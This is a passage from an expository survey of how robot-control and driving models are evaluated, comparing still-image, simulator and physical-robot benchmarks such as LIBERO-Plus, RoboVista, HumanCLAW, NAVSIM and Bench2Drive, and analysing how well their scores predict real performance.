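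As a control, the researchers applied the penalty to images from unrelated moments, and success with a moved camera fell to 25.8%. The benefit therefore depends on matching views of the same moment. They also trained the model on only part of the range of camera positions and still saw gains outside that range, most clearly when the camera moved sideways around the scene. All of the tests involved moving a camera, so they don't show whether the gains extend to other changes.

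*RageVLA* (2026) trains a small policy on LIBERO demonstrations with moved objects, new surroundings and paraphrased instructions. The policy scores 0.72 on LIBERO-PRO, against 0.53 for the best published model. LIBERO-PRO tests these kinds of change, so the score alone doesn't show how the policy would handle other kinds. In a separate check, the researchers gave the policy shuffled object positions but left the camera images correct, and success fell from 0.965 to 0.215, which shows that the policy uses object positions.

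New perturbations are a better test of whether robustness is general. LIBERO-MOR, released in November 2026, has 22, including delayed commands and errors in the robot's measurement of its own hand position. Chen and colleagues ran seven models, which succeeded in 79–97% of the unaltered tasks but 40–63% of the altered ones. π0.5 did best, but its success rate fell from 97.0% to 62.7%, below its 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus. The ranking also changed, with AVA-VLA one point ahead of CogACT on the unaltered tasks but almost nine points behind it on the altered ones.

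The new perturbations may be harder, so the lower scores don't prove that developers had tuned their models to LIBERO-Plus. Under motion blur, π0.5 kept 67% of its original success rate at the mildest setting, 36% at the middle one and 0.5% at the strongest. Any average over such settings depends on how strong the designers made them. A buyer can learn more from the results at each setting, provided someone has measured how much blur the robot's own camera produces.

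### What the simulator leaves out

LIBERO-Plus varies conditions within a single simulator, and some of the simulated objects are poor copies of real ones. Tsagkas and colleagues found that the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box, which their image-recognition model could not match to its name. A policy trained on LIBERO can memorise the box's appearance, but a VLM that knows what cream cheese packaging normally looks like is at a disadvantage.

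Physical contact is harder to simulate than appearance. A real carton may bend or slip, and a worn gripper may not close fully, but LIBERO-Plus has no category for friction, weight or wear. Its fog is an image filter, with the same limits as the artificial weather in earlier tests.

As in static tests, slow computation usually doesn't lower a model's score, because the simulation pauses until the model produces its next action. ΔWAM, for example, takes 0.43 seconds for each calculation. LIBERO-MOR tests part of this problem by delaying commands. With these delays, the seven models kept only 48% of their original success rate on average.

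The definition of success is also narrow. An attempt counts once the required conditions are true, such as the bowl being on the plate, so an arm that knocks over a glass on the way can still pass. Someone operating a real robot would also want to know how many objects it broke, how hard it hit them and whether it stopped when something went wrong.

Gains in simulation can still carry over to real robots. When Huang and colleagues repeated their paired-camera training on a physical arm, its success rate with the camera in a new place rose from 53.3% to 74.4%.

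## Do still-image tests predict what a robot can do? RoboVista, StaticEmbodiedBench and HumanCLAW

LIBERO-Plus needs a simulator, and trials on a physical arm take far more time and money. A VLM can answer a question about a photograph in a fraction of a second. If those answers predicted how well a robot performs, developers could skip much of the expensive testing. Several teams have measured both still-image accuracy and robot performance for the same models. The correlations they found range from strong to nonexistent, partly because the teams used the VLMs in different ways.

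### The case for static tests

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Static and Plugged*, estimate the cost of each kind of test for a single task.

| | Still images | Simulator | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $0 | $100–1,000 | over $10,000 |
| Preparation | minutes | hours to days | days to weeks |
| Time per sample | about 0.1 s | about 10 s | about 10 s |

The zero excludes the graphics processors that run the models, which every kind of test needs. Xiao and colleagues argue that most tasks succeed or fail at a few moments, such as when the robot picks out the right object or closes the gripper in the right place. Between those moments, the robot can take many different paths. They therefore test the model only on images of the decisive moments.

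Static tests are also safe, since a model that misjudges a photograph of a surgical wound injures nobody. They can also isolate one ability. When a robot drops a bowl, the cause may be a misread image, a bad plan or a weak grip. *RoboVista* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted the answers of two VLMs by type of mistake. (DriveBench's first author is a different Xie.) The smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misidentified an object, its state or its location in 30.2% of questions, compared with 20.3% for the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B. Errors in spatial reasoning remained a major problem even for the larger model. A developer can conclude that a bigger model would help with recognition but would not solve spatial reasoning, which would be hard to learn from counting a robot's failures.

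### RoboVista and its physical experiments

RoboVista has 474 multiple-choice questions covering 39 types of task in farming, driving, housework, industry and surgery, along with scenes from public robot datasets. Specialists wrote each question around a decision a real robot system has to make. One question is which object in a crowded bin to grasp next, and whether to use suction or a two-fingered gripper. Another is whether a surgical gripper has closed on the thread.

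RoboVista's questions are hard to answer without the images, so it avoids the main weakness of DriveBench. Guessing among five options scores 20%, and Qwen3-8B scored 25.1% from the text alone, compared with 46.8% for the version that received the images. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, scored 56.5%. The middle of the ranking is less certain. Sampling error is about 2.3 points, and GPT-5 scored 48.1% in the main results but 55.5% as the baseline of another experiment, a difference larger than the gap between second and tenth place.

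Xie and colleagues then checked whether the scores predict performance on real robots. They placed two robot arms so that the grippers were 10 to 40 centimetres apart. A VLM received pictures from a camera above the table and from one on each wrist. It had to estimate the distance between the gripper tips and write a list of moves, such as 10 centimetres left and 5 centimetres up, that would bring the right gripper into contact with the left. The arm carried out the list, and the joint sensors supplied the true distances. They tested 25 arrangements, five for each of five backgrounds, which included kitchen objects and plants.

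Models with higher RoboVista scores tended to make smaller errors. The correlation between score and final position error was −0.78, and the rank correlation, which uses only the models' order, was −0.93. For error in the estimated distance, the correlations were −0.70 and −0.75 respectively. This is evidence that a still-image test can predict physical performance, but its strength depends on the number of models tested, which the paper's text gives only as "multiple VLMs". With eight models, a measured correlation of −0.78 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to −0.96. With 15, the range would be about −0.45 to −0.92.

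The physical task was also similar to the written test. The VLM received still images and answered once, and the arm carried out the answer without querying the model again. A mistake added some centimetres of error but never changed the model's next input.

In a longer test, three VLMs guided a human operator of the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical research robot, through 16 stages of tying a surgical knot in a practice wound. At each stage the VLM answered a prepared question, and the operator followed the answer unless someone had to intervene. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had answered 76.1% of RoboVista's surgical questions correctly, reached stage 15 with up to three interventions. GPT-5 (63.0%) and Qwen2.5-32B (58.7%) reached stage 9. Without interventions, all three stopped at stage 2.

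The order of the models fits their scores, though GPT-5 led Qwen by only two answers on RoboVista's 46 surgical questions. But the scores did not indicate that every model would fail so early. Stage 2 required the model to point to a location in the image, which may be harder than choosing from five answers. A static test that required pointing could have revealed this failure.

Even without such an obstacle, 76% would be far too low for this job. If a model has a 76.1% chance of getting each of 16 stages right, and the stages are independent, it finishes the knot unaided in about 1.3% of attempts (0.761¹⁶). To finish it in 90% of attempts, the model would need a 99.3% chance of getting each stage right.

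### How StaticEmbodiedBench checks its own scores

StaticEmbodiedBench, the benchmark that Xiao and colleagues built on their argument, has 1,000 questions for VLMs and 100 tabletop tasks for VLAs. For the VLA tasks, a person steered a UR5 robot arm through each task, and a model's score depends on how far its proposed movements are from the recorded ones. A position error of 1 millimetre or less earns 100 points, and an error of a metre or more earns none. The scale is logarithmic, so an error of 1 centimetre earns 67 points and one of 10 centimetres earns 33. This scoring fits poorly with the argument that the path between decisive moments can vary, because a model loses points for taking a different but equally good path.

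To compare static scores with real performance, the team ran one VLA, Octo, on a physical UR5 arm in 50 of the tasks, and people scored each attempt. Across those tasks, the correlation between Octo's static and real-arm scores was 0.63 for position, 0.62 for orientation and 0.73 for the gripper, with an average of 0.66.

So Octo tended to do better in reality on tasks where its proposals were close to the human's movements. This could help a developer find the tasks that need more work. The result doesn't show that a model with a higher static score is a better robot policy, because only one model ran on the arm. A policy that was slightly less precise than Octo but corrected its errors along the way could score lower on all 50 tasks and still outperform it in reality.

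The researchers ran no such check for the VLM questions. They reason that high-level decisions are discrete choices, so the difference between static and interactive results "can often be negligible". One of their results suggests that a difference might arise when a robot has to judge its progress during a task, which it must do continually. The best VLM scored 88.7% when it had to plan a task at the outset, but 53.1% when it had to work out from an image taken midway how far the task had got and what should happen next.

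### HumanCLAW: reaching a seat and missing it

*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta and several universities, put nine VLMs in control of a simulated human body. At each step, the VLM receives the view from the body's eyes and a text record of earlier steps. It chooses an action for the next half second, such as walking a certain distance, turning by a certain angle or sitting down to a certain height. Separate software turns the choice into smooth movement. The body can walk into a wall or knock over a chair, but it can't lose its balance, so motor control causes few of the failures.

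The test has 1,218 episodes in 41 simulated houses. In 597 of them, the VLM must find a bed, couch or toilet, walk up to it and sit on it. In the other 621, the target is a chair, a potted plant or a television, and the episode ends on arrival. The first two columns of the table cover all 1,218 episodes, and the last covers only the 597 that involve sitting.

| Model | Found the object | Reached it | Sat on it |
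|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 64.9% | 42.4% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 58.5% | 21.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.1% | 28.7% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 13.9% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 51.0% | 20.9% | 0.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 46.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 44.6% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.8% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4.8 | 32.6% | 8.6% | 1.5% |

The best models had little trouble recognising the target. It came clearly into view in 69.9% of Gemini 3.1's episodes, and the model reported seeing it in 64.9%. The VLMs struggled to judge where their own bodies were. Across the nine models, the VLM found the object but failed to reach it in 3,706 episodes. In 20% of these, the body was within 20 centimetres of the object and the VLM kept going. In 14%, the body was stuck against an obstacle while the VLM kept ordering it forward. In 30%, the VLM reported that it had arrived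 when it was still too far away.

The models reached a seat in 726 episodes but failed to sit on it properly in 513 of them. In 58% of those failures, the VLM issued the sit command where there was nothing under the body. In another 14%, the body ended up on the wrong object or the floor. In 9%, the body landed on the seat but the VLM then moved it off, and in the remaining 19% the VLM never issued the sit command.

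Siyao and colleagues acknowledge that missing information may partly explain these results. The VLM gets no touch or joint signals, both of which a physical humanoid can measure. The scores also measure the whole system, not the VLM alone. In a trial of 100 episodes with Gemma-4-31B, successful arrivals fell from 27% to 2% after the removal of a step in which the model checks certain actions before carrying them out. Better software around the same VLM might therefore raise the scores considerably.

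HumanCLAW has no still-image test, but finding the object is the stage that depends most on perception. Across the nine models in the table, the correlation between finding the object and sitting on it is about 0.73, similar in size to RoboVista's result, though it drops to about 0.59 without Gemini 3.1. The model that found the most objects was also the best at sitting, but it still failed at sitting five times in six.

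### Current models

Newer models have not solved the sitting task. In October 2026, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, gave ten models 1,000 tests, including eight of the HumanCLAW sitting tasks. Every model failed all eight. In seven of the eight tasks, Gemini 4 Argon came within 20 centimetres of the seat and gave the order to sit. OpenAI's Astra did so in five. Eight attempts are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time would fail eight in a row about 6% of the time.

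The same study tests current models on spatial questions about images and videos, and on interactive planning and manipulation tasks. In the planning tasks, the model acts step by step in a simulated home or laboratory. The manipulation tasks use simulated arms. Across the ten models, the published spatial scores correlate at about 0.80 with planning success and 0.63 with manipulation success.

Much of that correlation comes from three open-weight models that did poorly on both the spatial questions and the planning tasks. Among the seven commercial models, the correlation between spatial and planning scores is only about 0.34. Astra and Qwen-Max scored 69.4% and 68.9% on the spatial questions, but Astra completed 80.3% of the planning tasks and Qwen-Max completed 36.9%. LIBERO scores were also of little use for comparing the leading models.

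Some failures in interactive tasks have causes that no question about an image would reveal. In one set of manipulation tasks, the models controlled the arm by writing short programs, and 95 of Qwen-Max's 200 turns contained syntax errors. In another task, the DeepSeek model moved the gripper to within 2.8 millimetres of its intended position above a ball, but four later checks showed that it had not grasped the ball.

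Rankings from interactive tests can also depend on the mix of tasks. Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Argon in manipulation by 47.8% to 44.0%, but when Huang and colleagues gave each of the 13 sources of tasks equal weight, Gemini led by 47.4% to 44.5%.

### Swapping the VLM inside a VLA

In the experiments so far, the VLM answered in text, much as it would in a question-answering test. To build a VLA, developers retrain the VLM to produce movements instead, which may change or erase the abilities that such a test measures.

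Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, built nine VLAs that differed only in the VLM inside. They added the same kind of action head to each VLM, which increased the parameter count by less than 1%, and trained the entire network on robot demonstrations. They then compared each VLM's general question-answering score with its VLA's success in three simulators.

In CALVIN, where the robot performs chains of five tasks in a scene with unfamiliar colours, the correlation was 0.84. It was −0.36 in SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO's long tasks. Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine VLMs, came last in CALVIN and first in SimplerEnv.

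None of these correlations is precise. With nine models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97 for CALVIN and from −0.83 to 0.40 for SimplerEnv. Six of the nine VLMs belong to the Qwen family. For the other three, Zhang and colleagues had to approximate the general score from a few specialised tests and then reduce it. In SimplerEnv, the VLAs' success rates span only 16 points. Each rate comes from 96 attempts, so its standard error is about five points, which could hide a moderate correlation.

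Experiments that changed one VLM at a time are stronger evidence. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL extra training on seven kinds of material, mostly questions about robot scenes, before turning it into a VLA. None of the seven improved control. For example, training on one set of questions about robot actions improved the VLM's performance on that set's own test by 60%, but the resulting VLA completed 3.76 tasks per chain in CALVIN, slightly fewer than the 3.86 without the extra training.

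The VLM's original training was still essential. When the researchers started the same network from random parameters, it completed only 1.38 tasks per chain. A robot policy evidently needs much of what a VLM learns, but further improvement in the VLM's question answering doesn't necessarily make the policy better at moving an arm.

The vision encoder appears to be the main reason. When the researchers kept it fixed during robot training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B completed one fewer task per chain. They also trained the newer Qwen3-VL-4B to predict robot movements from real photographs, then kept its encoder fixed while they built the VLA. Success in SimplerEnv was 45.7% when the encoder could change during the first step and 28.0% when it could not. An encoder trained to support answers in words seems to leave out details needed to control a gripper.

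The studies disagree partly because they used the VLMs differently after testing them. RoboVista's gripper experiment used each VLM in almost the same way as the written test, and the correlation was high. VLM4VLA retrained every part of the model after the test, and the score lost much of its predictive value. A static score is therefore more informative for a VLM that plans or answers questions in a robot than for one that a developer plans to turn into a VLA.

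### Comparing policies on physical arms

All VLM4VLA and HumanCLAW results come from simulators. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven VLAs on physical arms of the same type at seven universities. An evaluator chose any task and scene, then ran two policies from nearly the same starting arrangement without knowing which policies they were. The evaluator recorded which did better and scored each one's progress from 0 to 100.

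The evaluators made 612 such comparisons and, after each one, ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. They ranked the policies by average progress over all the attempts and used this as the reference ranking. About 100 paired comparisons were enough to approximate it well. The strongest policy in these 2025 results was π0-FAST-DROID, a version of π0 that produces its movements as tokens.

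A conventional evaluation of 17 fixed tasks on physical robots, with 44 attempts per policy, matched the reference ranking less closely. So a narrow set of tasks can give misleading results even on real robots. However, the paired comparisons had an advantage because they used the same tasks and scenes as the reference ranking.

To turn paired results into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ. The probability that policy A beats policy B is:

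P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If A's ability is higher by 1, A wins 73% of the comparisons. The win rate depends only on the difference, so adding 5 to both abilities doesn't change it. Two policies that almost always succeed can therefore produce the same ranking as two that almost always fail. Atreya and colleagues use an extended version that also estimates task difficulty, and they recommend reporting the progress scores alongside the ranking.

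### Ranking models and establishing reliability

Correlations have the same property as these rankings. In the following table, all the numbers are invented.

| Model | Still-image score | Success at threading a cable | Success at moving a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2% | 90% |
| B | 60% | 5% | 93% |
| C | 70% | 6% | 94% |
| D | 80% | 9% | 97% |
| E | 90% | 11% | 99% |

The still-image score has a correlation of 0.99 with success at both tasks and ranks the models correctly for each. A developer who can try only one of them on a robot should pick model E. But model E fails to thread the cable 89 times in 100, and the developer could not have learned this from its image score or the correlation.

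With results like these, the developer could fit a line for each task and use it to predict absolute success rates. A sixth model with an image score of 85% should then succeed about 10% of the time with the cable and 98% with the box. Fitting the lines requires robot trials, though, so the image test cannot replace those trials. The lines also apply only to that robot, those tasks and those conditions. In RoboVista's gripper experiment, the correlation of −0.78 means that the score accounts for about 61% of the variation in position error between models, so any prediction for a new model would have a wide margin of error.

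Establishing reliability takes far more trials than ranking does. RoboVista's 25 arrangements were enough to show a pattern across models, but a model that succeeded in all 25 could still have had a true failure rate as high as about 11%. RoboArena ran each policy 612 times. By the rule of three, even 612 successes would only have shown that the failure rate was below about 0.5%.

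## From recorded drives to simulated driving: NAVSIM, Bench2Drive and DriveHierarchy

Researchers cannot crash real cars to compare planners, so they test them on recorded drives, in simulators or with a mixture of the two. As in the RoboDriveVLM tests, a planner here is a model that proposes a path for the next few seconds, whether or not it contains a language model.

### Scoring a path against a recording

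In open-loop evaluation on nuScenes, a planner typically proposes six positions for the car, one for every half second of the next three seconds. The displacement error, or L2 error, is the distance between a proposed position p̂ and the position p that the human driver reached at the same moment. The average displacement error over n positions is:

ADE = (1/n) Σᵢ |p̂ᵢ − pᵢ|

If the six proposals are off by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 metres, the average is 0.45 metres. Researchers don't all calculate it the same way, as *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out, so figures from different papers aren't always comparable.

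The second common measure is the collision rate in the recorded scene. A program places a box the size of the car at each proposed position and checks whether it overlaps a vehicle or pedestrian in the recording. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* that the usual version of this check makes objects slightly too large, because it first draws them on a grid of half-metre squares. On that grid, about 2% of the human drivers' own paths counted as collisions, although none of the drivers had hit anything.

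### A planner without cameras

The same paper contains a more damaging result. Zhai and colleagues trained a small network that received no images, only 21 numbers giving the car's recent positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, two of the leading planners on nuScenes in 2023, which both used images from all around the car.

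Its collision rate was slightly higher than VAD's, at 0.19% against 0.14%, but the difference is only two or three of the 4,819 test cases. The command also contained part of the answer, because a program had derived it from where the human driver went next. Even without the command, the network's error was only 0.35 metres. Zhai and colleagues called their planner an "impractical toy" and used it only to show how little the test required.

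In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment more strictly. They removed the car's past positions from the input, since a human driver had produced them, and compared planners with and without data on the car's own motion. They also measured how often a proposed path crosses the edge of the road.

| Planner | Path error | Collision rate | Crosses road edge |
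|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Own motion and command, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

The camera planners matched the camera-free one on the two standard measures only when they also received the car's own motion. This is mainly because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, where continuing as before is usually right.

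Li and colleagues then gave VAD blank images, the control missing from the RoboDriveVLM comparison. VAD could no longer detect any objects, but its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed value it received, with the images intact, raised the error to 3.19 metres. The blank images also raised the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%.

The last column of the table shows why the choice of measure matters. When they also had data on the car's own motion, both camera planners stayed on the road more reliably than the camera-free one. An optional step in UniAD, which bends the path away from other road users, lowered its collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of crossing the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%. The two standard measures include collisions but not road-edge crossings, so a developer who looked only at them would have missed this increase.

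### NAVSIM: four seconds of simulation

The benchmark in *NAVSIM* (2024) also uses recorded drives, but it scores what would happen if the car followed the proposed path. *BLUE* (2026) describes the procedure. The planner receives the sensor data once and proposes a path for the next four seconds. Software then steers a simple model of the car along that path in steps of a tenth of a second, while everyone else on the road moves exactly as in the recording. The result is a composite called the PDM score:

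PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays within the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car keeps enough time between itself and a possible collision, and C measures comfort. EP is progress along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely have made. A safe, comfortable path with 80% of that progress scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or about 0.92. If the same path crosses the kerb, DAC is 0, which makes the total score 0.

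Unlike displacement error, this score doesn't penalise a safe path for differing from the human driver's. It also gives less credit for driving straight on when the road bends. But the planner sets its path at the start and gets no feedback on the consequences. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* introduced NAVSIM v2, which adds scenes in which the car starts slightly out of position or at a wrong angle, so the planner has to correct its course. The planner still makes only one plan from each starting point and cannot revise it.

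### Bench2Drive: driving in a simulator

Jia and colleagues released Bench2Drive in 2024 for CARLA, a simulator with towns, weather and traffic that reacts to the car. A planner drives 220 routes of about 150 metres (*Judge, Then Drive*, 2026), each with a difficult situation such as merging onto a motorway. An earlier CARLA test used routes of 7 to 10 kilometres, which *AdaWM* (2025) describes as hard to complete without errors. Short routes make it easier to tell which situations a planner can handle.

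The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 42. A separate success rate is the share of routes the car finishes without any violation.

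*WorkIng* (2026) compares two planners at simulated roadworks. Their driving scores were nearly the same, but one drove more aggressively and got further, while the other committed fewer violations. A replay cannot reveal this trade-off, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

A simulator doesn't rule out shortcuts. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller, which converts a planned path into steering, often steers towards the next point on the route instead of following the planned path. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames.

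On a subset of ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76 without this help, while VAD's hardly changed. A program with no sensors, the simulator's counterpart to the camera-free planners on nuScenes, scored 48.57 by driving towards the next route point at a constant 5 metres per second.

The test had also introduced its own distribution shift. In the training data, the route point was typically about 5 metres ahead of the car, but in UniAD's evaluation the median distance was 65 metres. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues moved the points closer, UniAD recovered to 26.06 and VAD rose to 59.32.

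Bench2Drive's comfort score had a different problem, which was that it rewarded standing still, because a stationary car gives a smooth ride. Across eight models, the score's correlation with time spent stationary was 0.97. UniAD and VAD had the two highest comfort scores and spent almost half their time stationary.

Some Bench2Drive results are still useful despite these faults. Of the eight models, only UniAD and VAD passed their paths to the default controller. SimLingo, a VLA that does its own steering, scored 87.68 on the full set of routes, far more than simply following route points would be expected to score. But the faults do mean that a closed-loop score doesn't necessarily reflect the planner's driving.

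### Why small errors compound

The controller helps so much because it keeps returning the car to the route. Without this correction, errors can compound, and a simple calculation shows how much.

Suppose a planner makes a mistake with probability e at each step, as long as the car is somewhere a human driver would have taken it. A replay puts the car back in such a place after every step, so the expected number of mistakes over T steps is e × T. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 0.1 mistakes per drive, or an average of one in every ten drives.

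In a closed loop, the first mistake may take the car somewhere unfamiliar. In the worst case, the planner then gets every remaining step wrong as well, so a first mistake at step t costs T − t + 1 points. The probability that the first mistake happens at any particular step is at most e. The expected cost is therefore at most:

e × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = e × T(T + 1)/2

With the same numbers, the loss is about 5 points, which is 50 times the loss in the replay. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the loss in the replay but roughly quadruples it here.

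The general limit is e × T², which gives 10 points. It is higher because e may be only an average over the drive. If all the risk falls on the first step, the probability of a mistake there is e × T, or 10%, and that mistake spoils all 100 steps.

A planner loses far fewer points if it can recover from mistakes. If it always returns to familiar situations within k steps, it loses at most about k points per mistake, or about e × T × k in total. With k = 5, that is 0.5 points, and the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. A planner that errs twice as often but recovers in five steps would lose about 1 point, while a more accurate planner that never recovers would lose 5. An open-loop test would rank these two in the wrong order because it measures e but not k.

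Developers can train a driving model to recover from errors such as drifting towards a kerb. Human drivers rarely do this, so ordinary recordings contain few examples of how to steer away. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ChauffeurNet, an earlier model whose developers added artificially disturbed situations to the training data.

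### Do NAVSIM scores predict Bench2Drive scores?

The worst case is pessimistic, since most small errors in a real car do no harm. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether open-loop scores are useful in practice. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results and found eight planners with scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive.

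| Planner | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM collision measure (NC) | NAVSIM progress (EP) | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
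| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation between the two overall scores is 0.90, the best evidence so far that a test on recorded drives can predict performance in a driving simulator. But the comparison includes only eight planners, so the true value could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 0.98. Some of the planners are also related, which makes the estimate even less certain.

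Displacement error did much worse and was of little use for predicting which planner would drive better. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between this error and the driving score for seven planners, where a useful measure would have a correlation close to −1. The seven pairs of numbers they print give about −0.14.

NAVSIM separated weak planners from strong ones better than it ranked the strong ones. It put three of the 28 pairs in the wrong order, all of them among the five planners with the highest NAVSIM scores. For those five alone, the rank correlation is 0.60. Chance may account for some of this, since a model's Bench2Drive score can vary by about five points between runs.

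The most obvious exception is SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, which they think led to penalties for driving too slowly. But by their own description, the version of Bench2Drive used for these scores reports slow driving separately and doesn't deduct it from the driving score. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which ranked below it there but above it on Bench2Drive. Excessive caution could still have lowered its score if the car got stuck and failed to finish, but the published scores don't show whether that happened.

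Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress had the highest correlation with the driving score, at 0.83, while the collision measure had only 0.45. The lower figure is weak evidence that avoiding collisions matters little, because the eight planners' collision scores barely differed, ranging from 97.8 to 99.5, and with so few planners the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9.

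Correcting the faults in Bench2Drive's controller does not change the ranking in this comparison. Both corrections together lower UniAD's score on the full set of routes from 45.81 to 37.58, but it was already last of the eight. UniAD does fall below VAD, which rises from 42.35 to 46.18 and is not in the comparison because it has no NAVSIM score in the study.

Open-loop results may be more dependable when a company compares versions of its own model. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Waymo study in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship as training data and computing power increased. The relationship held within one family of models but not between families.

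As with the robot tests, a good ranking is weak evidence of reliability. SparseDriveV2 was the best of the eight in the simulator but failed to complete 30% of the routes without a violation.

### From questions about the road to driving

The planners in that comparison all produce paths. Many VLMs in cars answer questions instead, and *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tests whether models that answer well also drive well. It has three levels of question. The first asks about a single picture, for example how many vehicles are visible or how far away the nearest one is. The second requires the model to combine images from several cameras or moments, for example to count vehicles without counting any twice. The third asks what a road user will do next, or in what order a set of pictures belongs.

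The same 15 open VLMs then drove a simulated car through 100 scenarios. Four times a second, the software sent the model a front camera image, an overhead picture of the route, the car's speed and the coordinates of the next points on the route. The model returned a steering value and a target speed.

The rank correlation with the driving score was 0.664 for first-level questions, which concern a single picture, 0.596 for the second level and 0.418 for the third. All three are positive, so models that answered better tended to drive better. It is less clear that simple questions predict driving better than difficult ones, because with 15 models the plausible ranges overlap widely, from about 0.2 to 0.9 for the first level and −0.1 to 0.8 for the third.

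None of the models could really drive. The best, Gemma-3-27B, scored 12.6 out of 100, and nine of the 15 scored less than 1.3. The scoring is strict, since it multiplies progress, safety and efficiency, and hitting a vehicle alone removes 80% of the points. Even so, the correlation is mostly between question scores and how badly the models drove. Models with similar question scores could also differ widely in driving. Gemma-3-12B and MiniCPM-V-4.5 scored 46.3% and 45.5% on the questions, but their driving scores were 0.7 and 5.4.

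A training experiment provides stronger evidence of a link. Qwen3-VL-8B's driving score rose from 0.90 to 8.02 after it was trained on the kinds of question where it was furthest behind the best model, without any driving practice. Extra training on questions didn't help the robot arms in VLM4VLA, but the driving model still gave its answers as text, which may explain the difference.

It is unclear which abilities improved the driving score. Training only on the single-picture questions raised it to 4.9, training on the second level to 5.2, and training on predictions alone to 4.6. Since such different questions helped about equally, some of the gain may come from something they share, such as familiarity with road scenes or practice at giving short answers in a fixed format. Training the model on unrelated questions in the same format could test this.

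The models also received the coordinates of the route, as the program without sensors did on Bench2Drive. A similar program would be a useful baseline here for measuring how many points a model can earn without sensor data about the road.

### Driving well without following instructions

A car can also drive safely without doing what the passenger asked. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of opposite instructions. A VLA starts twice from the same scene, where turning left and going straight are both safe, and is told to do one each time. A model that always turns left follows half of the instructions but never completes a pair. Swapping targets in LIBERO-Plus exposed the same kind of shortcut in robot arms.

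Six main systems each made 384 runs in CARLA, covering 64 pairs of instructions in three wordings. Together they carried out 118 instructions. In 110 of these cases (93.2%), the same system failed when given the opposite instruction.

That figure is less conclusive than it looks because the systems rarely carried out any instruction. The best of them, LMDrive, succeeded in 12.2% of its runs. If a system succeeds at random one time in ten, 90% of its successes on one instruction will have no matching success on the other, even if it treats both instructions alike. The percentage therefore doesn't show how often the systems ignored the instructions and how often they understood them but failed to carry them out.

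In a more direct test, on recorded drives from Waymo's public dataset, the instruction barely changed the paths that four VLAs planned. Across 441 pairs of instructions, the two reference paths were on average almost 4 metres apart, but the VLAs' paths differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres.

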